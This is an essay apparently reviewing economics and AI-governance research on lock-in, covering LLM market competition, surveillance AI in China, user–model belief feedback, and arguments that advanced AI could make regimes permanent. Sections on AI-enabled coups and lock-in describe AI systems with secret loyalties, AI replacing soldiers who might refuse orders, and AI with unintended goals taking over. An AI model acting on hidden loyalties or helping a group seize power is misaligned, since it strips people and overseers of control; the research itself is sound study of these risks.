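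Yet market leadership changed quickly over the same period. Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. Shares can shift this much even if few companies replace their suppliers, because companies more often add suppliers and most of the spending is new. If the market grew tenfold, a supplier that began with half of it would fall to a twentieth even if it kept every customer and each spent the same amount as before. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also found frequent turnover among the leading models, although most firms concentrated their use on a single model.

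Buyers move faster where switching is easy. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to models from many companies, so a developer can change models with little work. Taboga estimates the share of OpenRouter's traffic that went to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Share of the four US laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 64% |
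| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58 | 23% |

Companies sell AI output in tokens, which are fragments of words. The four laboratories lost most of their share in six months, even though their traffic nearly tripled. OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch, so these figures probably overstate how readily most buyers switch.

### Falling prices and scarce chips

Much of the traffic moved to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These models limit lock-in even for customers who never use them, because those customers would have reason to switch if a closed supplier raised its prices too far. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that open models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones.

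*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that prices for the cheapest class of models halve about every 13 months, but that prices for flagship models show no steady decline. Many customers seem to pay more than they need to. In mid-2025 closed models still handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, although open models reached some 90 percent of their performance at a fraction of the price. Taboga cites an estimate that switching could save about $25 billion a year worldwide.

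Not all of that premium is evidence of lock-in, because banks and hospitals may pay it for reliability, data protection and a supplier they can sue. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of OpenRouter's traffic, finds almost no relationship between a model's price and how much people use it, and suggests that people use closed models for more valuable tasks and open ones for bulk work. A company may still switch suppliers if the saving is large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

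Competition among models depends on a much more concentrated market for chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98 percent of the market for graphics processors in data centres. They also report that spending on computing power for the most advanced models had roughly tripled every year. If each laboratory's costs triple every year while the market's revenue doubles, the number of laboratories the market can support falls by a third annually.

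The number of competing laboratories has so far grown rather than shrunk. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival, but by November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original version. Investors funded this because they expected large future profits, and some of these laboratories may not survive if those profits don't come. Publishing a model's weights does not relieve a shortage of chips. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity within days, and it had to stop accepting new subscribers.

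There is little market evidence that any one AI model is locked in, and somewhat more that power is concentrated among the firms that supply computing. Korinek and Vipra worry more that a leading laboratory could use its best AI to build the next one faster, until no rival could catch up. Whether that could happen depends on how AI develops, which cannot be inferred from current market shares.

### Attempts to reverse lock-in

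In 2024 a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome and the Gemini AI app, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. Google may still pay to be the default, but the final judgment of December 2025 limits such contracts to one year. Both Google and the government have appealed.

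The search experiment helps predict which remedies would work. Allcott and colleagues used their model to simulate several changes to the US desktop market, where they put Bing's initial share at 11 percent.

| Change | Effect on Bing's share (percentage points) | Effect on the average user's welfare per year |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when someone first installs Chrome | +1.3 | Small gain |
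| Bing as the default on every browser | +39 | −$73 |
| Bing as the default first, then a choice screen | +15 | About zero |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | Close to zero | About zero |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | +13 | +$6 |

Data sharing does little in the simulation for two reasons. Google's data would raise the share of Bing's result pages that get a click from 23.5 to only 24.8 percent. Users also seem to respond weakly to quality. When the experimenters secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, its market share fell by a statistically insignificant 3.4 points. The one-year limit on contracts might do more if a rival outbids Google for a default and people then discover that they like the rival.

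The data-sharing result rests on stronger assumptions than the other simulation results. All of these simulations include only Google and Bing, and they leave out the possibility that AI chatbots will replace much of web search, which Mehta gave considerable weight. If that happens, a new technology will have weakened Google's dominance more than the court did, much as compact discs weakened the dominance of records.

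The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets rules for the largest platforms in advance instead of waiting for a court case. Since March 2024 it has required them to offer choice screens for browsers and search engines, and to let people take their data elsewhere. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that choice screens will change little, and they note that an earlier choice screen on European Android phones had only a small effect.

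The Act's rule on messaging is potentially more powerful. WhatsApp must exchange messages with smaller services that ask for it, and the first of these connected in late 2025. This creates a converter, which lets people leave a network one at a time. But it doesn't help someone on Instagram who wants other people to stop using Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues favour addressing that problem by restricting design features that make people afraid of being left out.

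### Governments that buy surveillance AI

Courts and regulators can loosen a company's hold on its customers because they stand outside the market. When a government uses AI to stay in power, there may be no outside body that can loosen its hold. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, looks for this kind of entrenchment by combining records of almost 3 million Chinese government contracts with news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020.

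Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area. To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the four economists used weather conditions such as rain, which affect the likelihood of protest but are outside officials' control. In places that had already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

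The firms that won these contracts also benefited, producing about 49 percent more software products over the next two years, including products for private customers, and becoming more likely to export. Protest thus led to spending on surveillance, which made protest rarer and the surveillance industry stronger. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites also spend more to keep control when it is under threat, but the spending doesn't make control cheaper in future.

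This evidence concerns governments, but it covers local unrest rather than the survival of a regime. Places that buy AI may also hire more police or change their policies, and the comparison can only partly account for these changes. If surveillance makes journalists more cautious, news reports may exaggerate the fall in unrest. A regime that prevents protest is also still exposed to coups, which have toppled authoritarian leaders far more often than uprisings have.

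In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions spread through many Chinese cities, all of which had extensive camera networks. Police later traced some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance did not stop people from acting together, though it may have helped to stop the protests from growing into a lasting movement.

The same economists extended the work to other countries in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of unrest, and that their political institutions tended to deteriorate around the time they bought it. This correlation can't establish that the AI caused the decline, since a government that is already becoming more repressive has a reason to buy it.

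### Feedback between users and language models

Beliefs might also become locked in without any government trying to control them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a language model learns opinions from its users and repeats them back, and the users take its answers as independent confirmation.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes new observations all the time, but also consults the AI, which has learned from everyone's current beliefs. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Every trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

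(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product of the number of people and the two weights is 0.25, so the feedback dies away and everyone eventually learns the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4. After ten rounds of feedback, people have in effect counted their first few observations about a million times. New observations then carry too little weight to change the group's beliefs, and it becomes certain of whatever the early ones happened to suggest. As in Arthur's model of competing technologies, chance events at the start determine the outcome.

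Lock-in occurs whenever the product is above 1. Having millions of users may not be enough to reach that threshold, because Qiu and colleagues note that the weights probably shrink as the group grows. Few people give a survey of 5 million strangers the weight of 5 million friends. The result also depends on people never realising that the AI is repeating their own views. The model has only one AI, whereas people now use many competing ones. Competition would weaken the loop if those systems learned from different users, but much less if they all trained on the same material.

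The team next ran a simulation with language models in place of people. A hundred copies of a small OpenAI model held opinions on disputes taken from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions, and then revised their own. On all four topics, opinions that started far apart converged near one extreme. But the simulated people had instructions to consult and trust the authority, and they received no new evidence from the world, which was the main thing that might have changed their opinions.

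Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time and start to fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

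Results for the first prediction were mixed. On moral, political and religious topics, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The second prediction had stronger support. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data. In an analysis that followed individual heavy users and controlled for other influences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance.

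These data record what people typed into one product, which may differ from what they believed. People may bring different tasks to a new version, or need fewer follow-up questions because its answers are better, and either could make their messages more alike. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and do not know why variety fell when the versions changed. They suggest a better test, in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users. This could show whether the chatbot changes people's opinions, and a longer trial could show whether people change their minds again when they meet contrary evidence.

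## Could advanced AI make institutions permanent?

Every state so far has depended on people, who grow old, disagree with their leaders and sometimes refuse orders. AI that could do all of a government's work might end that dependence. No such government exists, so the evidence consists of arguments about what would be technically feasible.

The most detailed argument is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but not that it is far more intelligent. They conclude that an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could then pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. To do so, it would have to preserve a record of its goals, keep acting on them, and stop anyone from interfering.

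### Preserving the goals

A written constitution records only a small part of what its drafters thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of genetic engineering. But an AI system could learn the views of an institution's founders in detail, discuss difficult cases with them, and later rule on questions they never considered.

Computers could store such a system almost without error. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1 percent chance of damage in a year, and a machine resets all the copies to the majority value every year. The chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is about 0.03 percent with three copies and about one in 2 billion with 11. Keeping the chance of any error among a trillion digits that low takes only 29 copies of each, and modern error-correcting codes need much less duplication. The calculation assumes that the copies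 fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them in many places, where only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

The claim about storage is one of the strongest parts of the argument, but storing rules does not make anyone obey them. No government follows the Soviet constitution, for example, even though its text survives intact.

### Acting on them

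Institutions today delegate their work to people who also want other things, such as status or survival. AI systems might not want those things if developers could reliably give them the intended goals. Nobody yet knows how to do that, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires only an easier version of the task. The systems need not be smarter than people, and they could be slow and expensive because a dominant institution could ban better rivals. If developers never solve the problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with unintended goals to take over, which could also be permanent.

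Even a well-designed AI system might change its goals as it learned about the world. The institution could limit this by resetting its systems often and testing them in simulated crises. For hard cases, it could run several fresh copies of the original system, present the arguments to each in a different order, and follow the majority. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

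A majority vote can remove random drift, but not the effect of an argument that persuades every copy. A copy that had not heard the argument could raise the alarm, but it could not tell whether the others had been corrupted or had learned something true. An institution whose priority was to prevent drift could forbid such arguments, or stop scientific and philosophical progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could last millions of years on Earth, because it could choose to stagnate. Because they cannot rule out every source of drift, they are less sure about institutions that keep learning.

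### Preventing interference

Natural disasters would pose little danger to an institution with backups around the world. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust and killing crops, but AI systems don't need crops and could run on nuclear power.

People are a greater threat, and the institution could assign an AI system to watch each of them. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain. At that price, constant surveillance would cost $88,000 per person a year, or about $700 trillion in total, several times world output. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be less than 1 percent of world output. Finnveden and colleagues cite historical rates at which such a fall would take between 12 and 39 years. They think such complete surveillance would be unnecessary, as long as the institution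 could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space.

The table applies the argument to the ways in which past regimes have ended.

| Past cause of collapse | How AI might remove it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Coups | AI systems replace soldiers and officials who might change sides | A flaw or secret loyalty shared by many systems |
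| Popular revolt | Surveillance and automated forces suppress it | Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
| A ruler's death | Medicine stops ageing, or an AI system rules | A ruler's change of mind |
| Economic failure | AI systems produce whatever the institution needs | Exhausted resources |
| New technologies and ideas | The institution controls or stops progress | Discoveries that it failed to foresee |
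| Foreign conquest or influence | No independent foreign power remains | Breakaway regions and alien civilisations |

The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because most lose power for other reasons.

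Of the things that end regimes, foreign conquest is the hardest for technology alone to eliminate. If the risk of conquest were 1 percent a year, a regime would last only a century on average, even if AI removed every other danger. The conclusion that AI could make institutions permanent therefore depends as much on assuming that the regime dominates the world as on any assumption about AI.

Finnveden and colleagues do not estimate how likely such an institution is, but they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. Cybersecurity is their main source of doubt about how much control this would require, because a single hack could do more damage in a highly centralised world. They also say institutions that keep reflecting on ethics might all end up with similar values. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could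 lock in whatever values they started with.

### Becoming permanent by degrees

A regime does not need all this technology when it takes power. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The exit rate, k, shows what this would require. Suppose a regime's exit rate starts at 5 percent a year and halves every ten years. Its cumulative risk of ending is then

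0.05 × 10 / ln 2 ≈ 0.72

and it has a 49 percent chance of lasting forever. If the rate halves only every 20 years, the chance is 24 percent. But truly permanent rule requires improvements in security that never stop, whereas rule for a thousand years does not.

MacAskill also describes kinds of lock-in that do not need a dictator. People might choose to make their own religious or political beliefs unshakeable. Parents and AI companies might design new minds that share the moral views of the day, which would remove the disagreement between generations that has often led to moral progress. A dictatorship whose citizens were designed to approve of the regime would not need to monitor them.

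He expects events this century to narrow the range of possible futures, reducing the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgment and does not come from a model or data set.

### Seizing power with AI

A small group might use AI to take over a country before anyone has built a lasting institution. Coup plotters have always needed other people to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that persist after the military adopts the systems. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing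 weapons.

To guard against these routes, they propose that AI systems refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders inspect the systems for secret loyalties, and that several independent bodies have access to the most capable ones.

Taking power with AI would not automatically make that power permanent. The new ruler's own AI systems might be secretly loyal to someone else, and anything that made the first coup easier could make the next one easier too. The ruler would need trustworthy ways to inspect AI systems, which a democracy would also need to prevent the coup. Evidence from existing technology concerns much weaker tools. The facial-recognition systems studied in *AI-tocracy* helped Chinese officials prevent protests, but human police still had to act on what the cameras recorded.

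### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone setting out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people largely because they need them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers, who are also their customers. About 60 percent of US output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP.

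Once AI becomes better and cheaper than human workers, companies that keep employing people lose business to those that use AI. Governments face similar pressure from foreign rivals. As wages fall, governments rely less on taxing workers and more on taxing AI profits, so they have less reason to pay for schools or respect voters. Automated police can also carry out orders that human officers might refuse. Companies can use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to regain economic power through politics.

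In the simplified version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, if automated policing reduced citizens' average strength to a tenth, an elite ruling without democracy would cut its spending on power from 1.39 to 0.37, yet its chance of getting its way would rise from 75 to 97.5 percent.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state to oil-rich countries whose governments are funded by resource revenue and can neglect their citizens. The comparison supports the idea that dependence on taxpayers matters, but it does not show that losing this dependence always ends democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, though it still needed its citizens as workers and soldiers.

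*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that accounts like this include only feedback that makes the problem worse. They describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies and changed how others used them. People might also react to what they expect AI to do long before it could replace them, and political conflict could change how AI develops.

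Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect pressures in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another and weaken it. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline hard to believe, but it does not show that the opposition would win. A strike can work only while employers still need the strikers, so opposition is most likely to succeed early, when the danger is also hardest to prove.

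This kind of lock-in would not require anyone to preserve a set of goals. Governments and companies could keep changing for centuries without people ever regaining their influence.

### Fortunes that never disperse

Inequality has limits in today's economy partly because machines need workers. As owners accumulate machines, each additional one earns less, while workers become more valuable and their wages rise. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that this correction will fail once robots can do all human work. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and the families who were richest at that point could stay ahead indefinitely.

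Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded shares more than 0.9. Differences in saving would widen the gap. If capital earns 10 percent a year, a family that saves nine tenths of that income grows 9 percent richer each year, and one that saves half grows 5 percent richer. After a century, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's has grown about 42-fold.

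Wars and extravagant heirs have broken up large fortunes in the past. Trammell and Patel think wars might become rarer in a more stable world, and AI trustees could stop heirs from spending the money. They recommend a global, progressive tax on capital, because owners could quickly move their investments out of any single country that imposed one.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that capital can outgrow labour forever only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting. Rapid progress raises depreciation by making machines obsolete sooner. If machines lose 30 percent of their value a year and savers require 3 percent, capital must keep earning more than 33 percent, however much of it there is. Otherwise capital's share might stop at 70 or 80 percent.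 This would leave workers with some income, but it would not prevent rich families from staying rich. The required return would fall if progress slowed and machines stayed useful for longer.

Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger before full automation. If a tax reduces the return on saving, people save less and build fewer machines, so the remaining workers produce less and earn lower wages. Owners can't avoid a worldwide tax by moving their capital, but they can still save less. The objection matters much less once wages are a tiny part of income.

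People might still pay for human work. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas described an experiment in which people offered more for an art print if a person had made it. The premium shrank when there were 500 copies, apparently because buyers no longer felt a connection with the artist. Imas thinks demand for human contact could support many jobs, including parts of medicine and teaching. Trammell expects people to spend more on new automated goods instead. A Mongolian in 1400 might have predicted that rich descendants with plenty of horses and yogurt would spend the rest of their money on singers, but those descendants found many other things to buy. Both economists consider the outcome uncertain.

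Even an enormous fortune depends on someone enforcing the owner's claim to it. A government could confiscate the owner's robots or tax them heavily, so wealth can be permanent only if the political system that protects it is also permanent. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation if ordinary people keep enough power to demand a share, but they expect this to require deliberate effort.

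### Competition between values

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes two processes that could stop values from changing. An immortal ruler could take over the world and suppress dissent, or many competing groups could evolve until the values best suited to survival became the most common. The second process doesn't require anyone's plan to succeed, and it may produce values that nobody would have chosen.

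Finnveden and colleagues reply that competition would matter much less if AI systems were equally good at gaining power for any goal. A group devoted to art could then defend itself as well as a group devoted to conquest. But its goals would still affect how it used its resources. On Trammell and Patel's account, the most patient savers would come to own nearly everything, so groups that spent their wealth on art would fall behind those that reinvested it, even with identical AI advisers. Preventing this would require a dominant power or an agreement that limited growth.

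Some values may also be too vague to preserve. An AI system might be instructed to protect democracy in a world where people can make digital copies of themselves. If each copy gets a vote, one person could win an election by making a billion of them. If copies get no vote, the system may deny political rights to most of the population. A stored mind could choose an answer, but no record of the founders' views would settle whether that answer preserved democracy or replaced it. The institution might survive either way, but it could preserve the interpreter's authority instead of the original value.

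Rivals with equally good technology would make dominance harder to achieve. MacAskill suggests two ways lock-in could happen anyway. Countries could sign a treaty and build military AI systems that enforce it, provided that each side could verify what the other had built. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that every regime was safe within its own borders. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually overcame both. MacAskill thinks the advantage could last much longer between star systems, where the first settlers of a system might keep it indefinitely. Before interstellar settlement, a regime would be safe only as long as no rival found a new way to attack.

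### Small exit rates and the discount rate

An institution has at least an even chance of lasting a million years only if its exit rate averages no more than about 0.7 in a million per year. If it faces five independent dangers of equal size, each must average no more than about 0.14 in a million per year. No historical record could confirm rates this low, so confidence in them must rest entirely on the engineering argument.

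Lock-in can be very costly even if it is not permanent. Suppose that replacing a bad arrangement today would improve welfare by v each year, until the arrangement would have ended anyway. With pure time preference ρ, the value of the change is

∫ v · e^(−(ρ + k)t) dt = v / (ρ + k)

The table shows this value in years of the improvement.

| Pure time preference, ρ | Exit rate of 5% | Exit rate of 0.1% | Increase |
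|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 50 times |
| 1% | 16.7 | 91 | 5.5 times |
| 2% | 14.3 | 48 | 3.3 times |

If AI cut the exit rate from 5 to 0.1 percent a year, changing the arrangement beforehand would become 50 times as valuable to someone with no pure time preference, but only 3.3 times as valuable to someone who discounts welfare at 2 percent a year. Making the arrangement fully permanent would raise the value of the change from 1,000 years' worth of benefits to infinity for the first person, but only from 48 years' worth to 50 for the second. People who discount heavily can therefore worry a lot about lock-in while caring little whether it lasts a thousand years or a million.

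The chance of extinction also limits these values, because a regime cannot outlast humanity unless AI systems continue it. With a hazard rate of 0.1 percent and no pure time preference, the increase is about 25-fold instead of 50-fold.

The formula leaves out the difficulty of making the change, which would probably rise as the exit rate fell, because the features that made an arrangement last would also make it harder to replace. Most of the opportunity for change therefore comes before the lock-in.

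### Locking in good institutions

Permanent institutions could also protect things worth keeping. Finnveden and colleagues give basic human rights and a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation as examples. A society may also need some lasting safeguards to stop a future tyrant from imposing a worse lock-in.

The danger is that people may be wrong about what is good. Suppose a proposed institution has a 90 percent chance of being good, in which case it adds 1 to welfare each year, and a 10 percent chance of being bad. It has no effect after it ends. The table uses a ρ of 1 percent and compares three ways of setting up the institution.

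| How long the institution lasts | Expected value if a bad one costs 1 a year | Expected value if a bad one costs 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Forever, whether good or bad | 80 | −10 |
| Exit rate of 1% if good, 5% if bad | 43 | 28 |
| Exit rate of 0.1% if good, 5% if bad | 80 | 65 |

Making the institution permanent is better than leaving it exposed to ordinary politics if the possible harm is small, but it makes the project harmful overall if a mistake could be ten times as bad as success is good. The third arrangement does at least as well in both cases, because people can remove a bad institution while a good one survives.

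Finnveden and colleagues favour a similar arrangement, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. AI enforcement could protect elections from coups and foreign attack while leaving voters free to change the law. But this works only if voters can recognise mistakes and the enforcers obey them when they do.

Option value favours making such commitments slowly, starting with protections that most people already accept and leaving disputed values open. But waiting is also risky if a less careful group is ready to act first. An emergency government could also promise to use AI enforcement for only a few years, then use that time to make sure nobody could hold it to the promise.

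## Why economists have written little about existential risk

Economists have studied power, persistence and growth for decades, but most of the arguments about whether AI could make a regime permanent come from philosophers and AI researchers. In his 2026 Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh said that economists had largely neglected human extinction as well. The available counts of papers only partly support that view.

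### Counting the papers

For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched an open index of research for documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437, and the yearly number rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. They grouped the documents by shared references. The ten groups include AI, climate change, pandemics and food security, but not economics. The search misses work by economists who use other words for the same dangers, such as "disaster", and it doesn't measure how much economics journals publish on the subject.

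Climate change offers a better-measured comparison. In *Why are economists letting down the world on climate change?* (2019), Oswald and Stern searched nine general economics journals for "climate", "carbon" or "warming" and removed irrelevant results by hand, such as papers on the climate of industrial relations. That left 57 articles out of about 77,000, or one in 1,350, with none in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

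The fraction overstates the neglect. In *Economics Research in the Twenty-First Century*, Gomes counts 11,356 articles in seven leading journals between 2000 and 2024, or about 450 a year. At a similar pace, 77,000 articles would go back many decades, to when hardly anyone was studying global warming. Gomes classes 2.4 percent of the newer articles as environmental, though not all of them concern the climate.

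The choice of journals matters even more. In *Economics research and climate change*, Gaeta, Ghinoi and colleagues (2021) found 3,364 documents on climate change in 136 of 190 leading economics outlets. *Ecological Economics* published 559 of them, the *American Economic Review* published 22, and three other prestigious general journals published seven between them. According to Rethinking Economics' *Economics Journals’ engagement in the planetary emergency*, 71 percent of the top 300 journals gave less than 1 percent of their articles to climate change between 2000 and 2019.

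Economists have written about climate change, but mostly in specialist journals. Jehn and colleagues found no journal, inside or outside economics, that covers the whole subject of existential risk. Some research on parts of the subject has still appeared in top economics journals without being labelled as such, including the studies of colonial institutions, Peru's forced labour and medieval pogroms, Jones's *Life and Growth*, and Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes*. The scarcest work is on how likely extinction or permanent tyranny is, and on how to prevent them.

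### The papers that economists can publish

Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, blame the profession's unwritten rules about method. They say almost every academic economics paper has to offer a theory, estimate a causal effect or build a structural model.

Theory papers introduce a mechanism or work out what follows from a set of assumptions, as Ramsey did for saving. Economists value results that apply widely, which discourages work on a single setting, even an important one such as China's regulation of AI.

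Papers on causal effects estimate how one thing changes another, such as how class size affects later earnings. This usually takes a large dataset and an accident that affected only some people. Most large datasets start in the 1980s or 1990s, and none includes human extinction. Papers that describe a trend, explain an outcome as a whole or forecast the future are much harder to publish.

Structural models represent a particular market or policy using numbers taken from data, and economists use them to calculate what a different policy would do. Noy and Noy think this approach comes closest to what long-term research needs, because it combines theory with several kinds of evidence.

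Economists may use interviews and case studies to motivate a paper, but not as its main evidence, and they seldom use pooled expert forecasts. An economist's career gains little from books or from articles in journals outside economics, even *Nature* and *Science*. Tenure and promotion depend heavily on five journals: the *American Economic Review*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. Most of these journals' editors come from a few American departments, so a small group decides which questions are worth asking.

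Noy and Noy trace these rules to a bias that George Akerlof described in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020). He argued that economists reward "hard" research, meaning mathematical and quantitative work that gives precise answers, over "soft" research, and so ignore important problems that are difficult to study this way. A balanced profession would accept weaker evidence on a question when more depends on the answer.

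The rules also treat evidence as all or nothing. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a safety measure works and finds three independent pieces of weak evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the measure works than if it doesn't. The odds rise to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89 percent. A referee who dismisses each piece because it doesn't establish cause and effect stays at 50 percent. But the calculation fails if the three pieces share a source, as expert opinions often do. Noy and Noy accept that strict standards have benefits, since economists are less likely than other social scientists to mistake a correlation for a cause.

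### Rules that many economists dislike

*What's Worth Knowing?* (Andre and Falk, 2025) surveyed more than 10,000 economists. Most wanted economics to become more policy-relevant, multidisciplinary and disruptive, and to cover a wider range of topics. They greatly underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed. Because researchers choose projects that they expect colleagues to reward, this mistake can keep unpopular norms in place.

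Oswald and Stern suspect a similar trap in climate economics, where few economists write about the subject because few others do. They call it a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change what they do.

Mistaken beliefs about what other economists would approve could deter submissions. Suppose a paper needs the approval of an editor and two referees, and 60 percent of economists would approve it. If the three decide independently, the paper has a 22 percent chance of acceptance. An author who thinks that only 30 percent would approve puts the chance below 3 percent and writes something else. Correcting such beliefs would bring in more submissions, but most would still fail because any one of the three can stop a paper.

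However, the survey was about economics in general. Economists who want bolder research may want it on housing or poverty and have no interest in extinction.

### Climate change and AI as test cases

If Noy and Noy are right, economists should do well on long-term questions that theory can answer and badly on the rest. They find that economists have contributed a great deal to abstract frameworks, including Ramsey's work on saving and Weitzman's dismal theorem. But we can learn little from such frameworks about where the dangers come from or how to reduce them.

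For climate change, Noy and Noy criticise the formula for damage in Nordhaus's early model:

D = 0.00236 · T²

D is the share of world output lost and T is warming in degrees Celsius. Under this formula, three degrees of warming would reduce output by 2.1 percent, and six degrees would reduce it by 8.5 percent, or about four years of growth at 2 percent. The formula uses a single fixed coefficient, with no range of uncertainty, and includes no threshold beyond which damage suddenly accelerates. Statistical studies of past weather have a similar gap, because no climate catastrophe occurred in recent decades.

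This case fits their argument less neatly than they suggest, because a coefficient with so little support is not hard evidence, even inside a mathematical model. Jones's paper on AI also reached a leading journal with hazard rates he had called made up. He had a good defence, since his rule works for any rate a reader prefers. Still, both cases suggest that economists care more about a paper's mathematical form than about how well anyone knows the numbers in it. A forecast from 50 experts might be better informed than an invented hazard rate and still be harder to publish.

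Noy and Noy found that most economic research on AI concerned automation, jobs and inequality over short periods. Prominent economists had begun to write about much more powerful AI, but all the examples Noy and Noy listed were working papers or book chapters. An economist would gain more from estimating the effects of past automation than from asking which institutions would protect people if AI suddenly became far more capable.

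One later paper's success supports their account. *AI-tocracy*, the study of facial recognition and unrest in China, appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023. It bears on whether AI could entrench a regime, but it also follows the profession's rules by using a large dataset and estimating a causal effect, which it does using variation in the weather.

### Other explanations

A different reason for the neglect, according to Leigh, is that economists' tools suit small changes and risks that markets can price, and extinction is neither. He also refers to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks with known odds and uncertainties without them. The guide *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* adds that economists like to study trade-offs, so they may have trouble publishing models in which a catastrophe pushes the answer to an extreme.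 Jones's simple rule gives such an answer when it implies that society should not use the AI at all.

Economists do study rare and very large losses when they have records of them. In a well-known 2006 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Robert Barro estimated the chance of economic disaster from the wars and depressions of the twentieth century and examined how that chance affects financial markets. This suggests that missing data is a bigger obstacle than the size or rarity of the loss. But missing data can't be the whole explanation, because theory papers need none and researchers have plenty of data on the climate.

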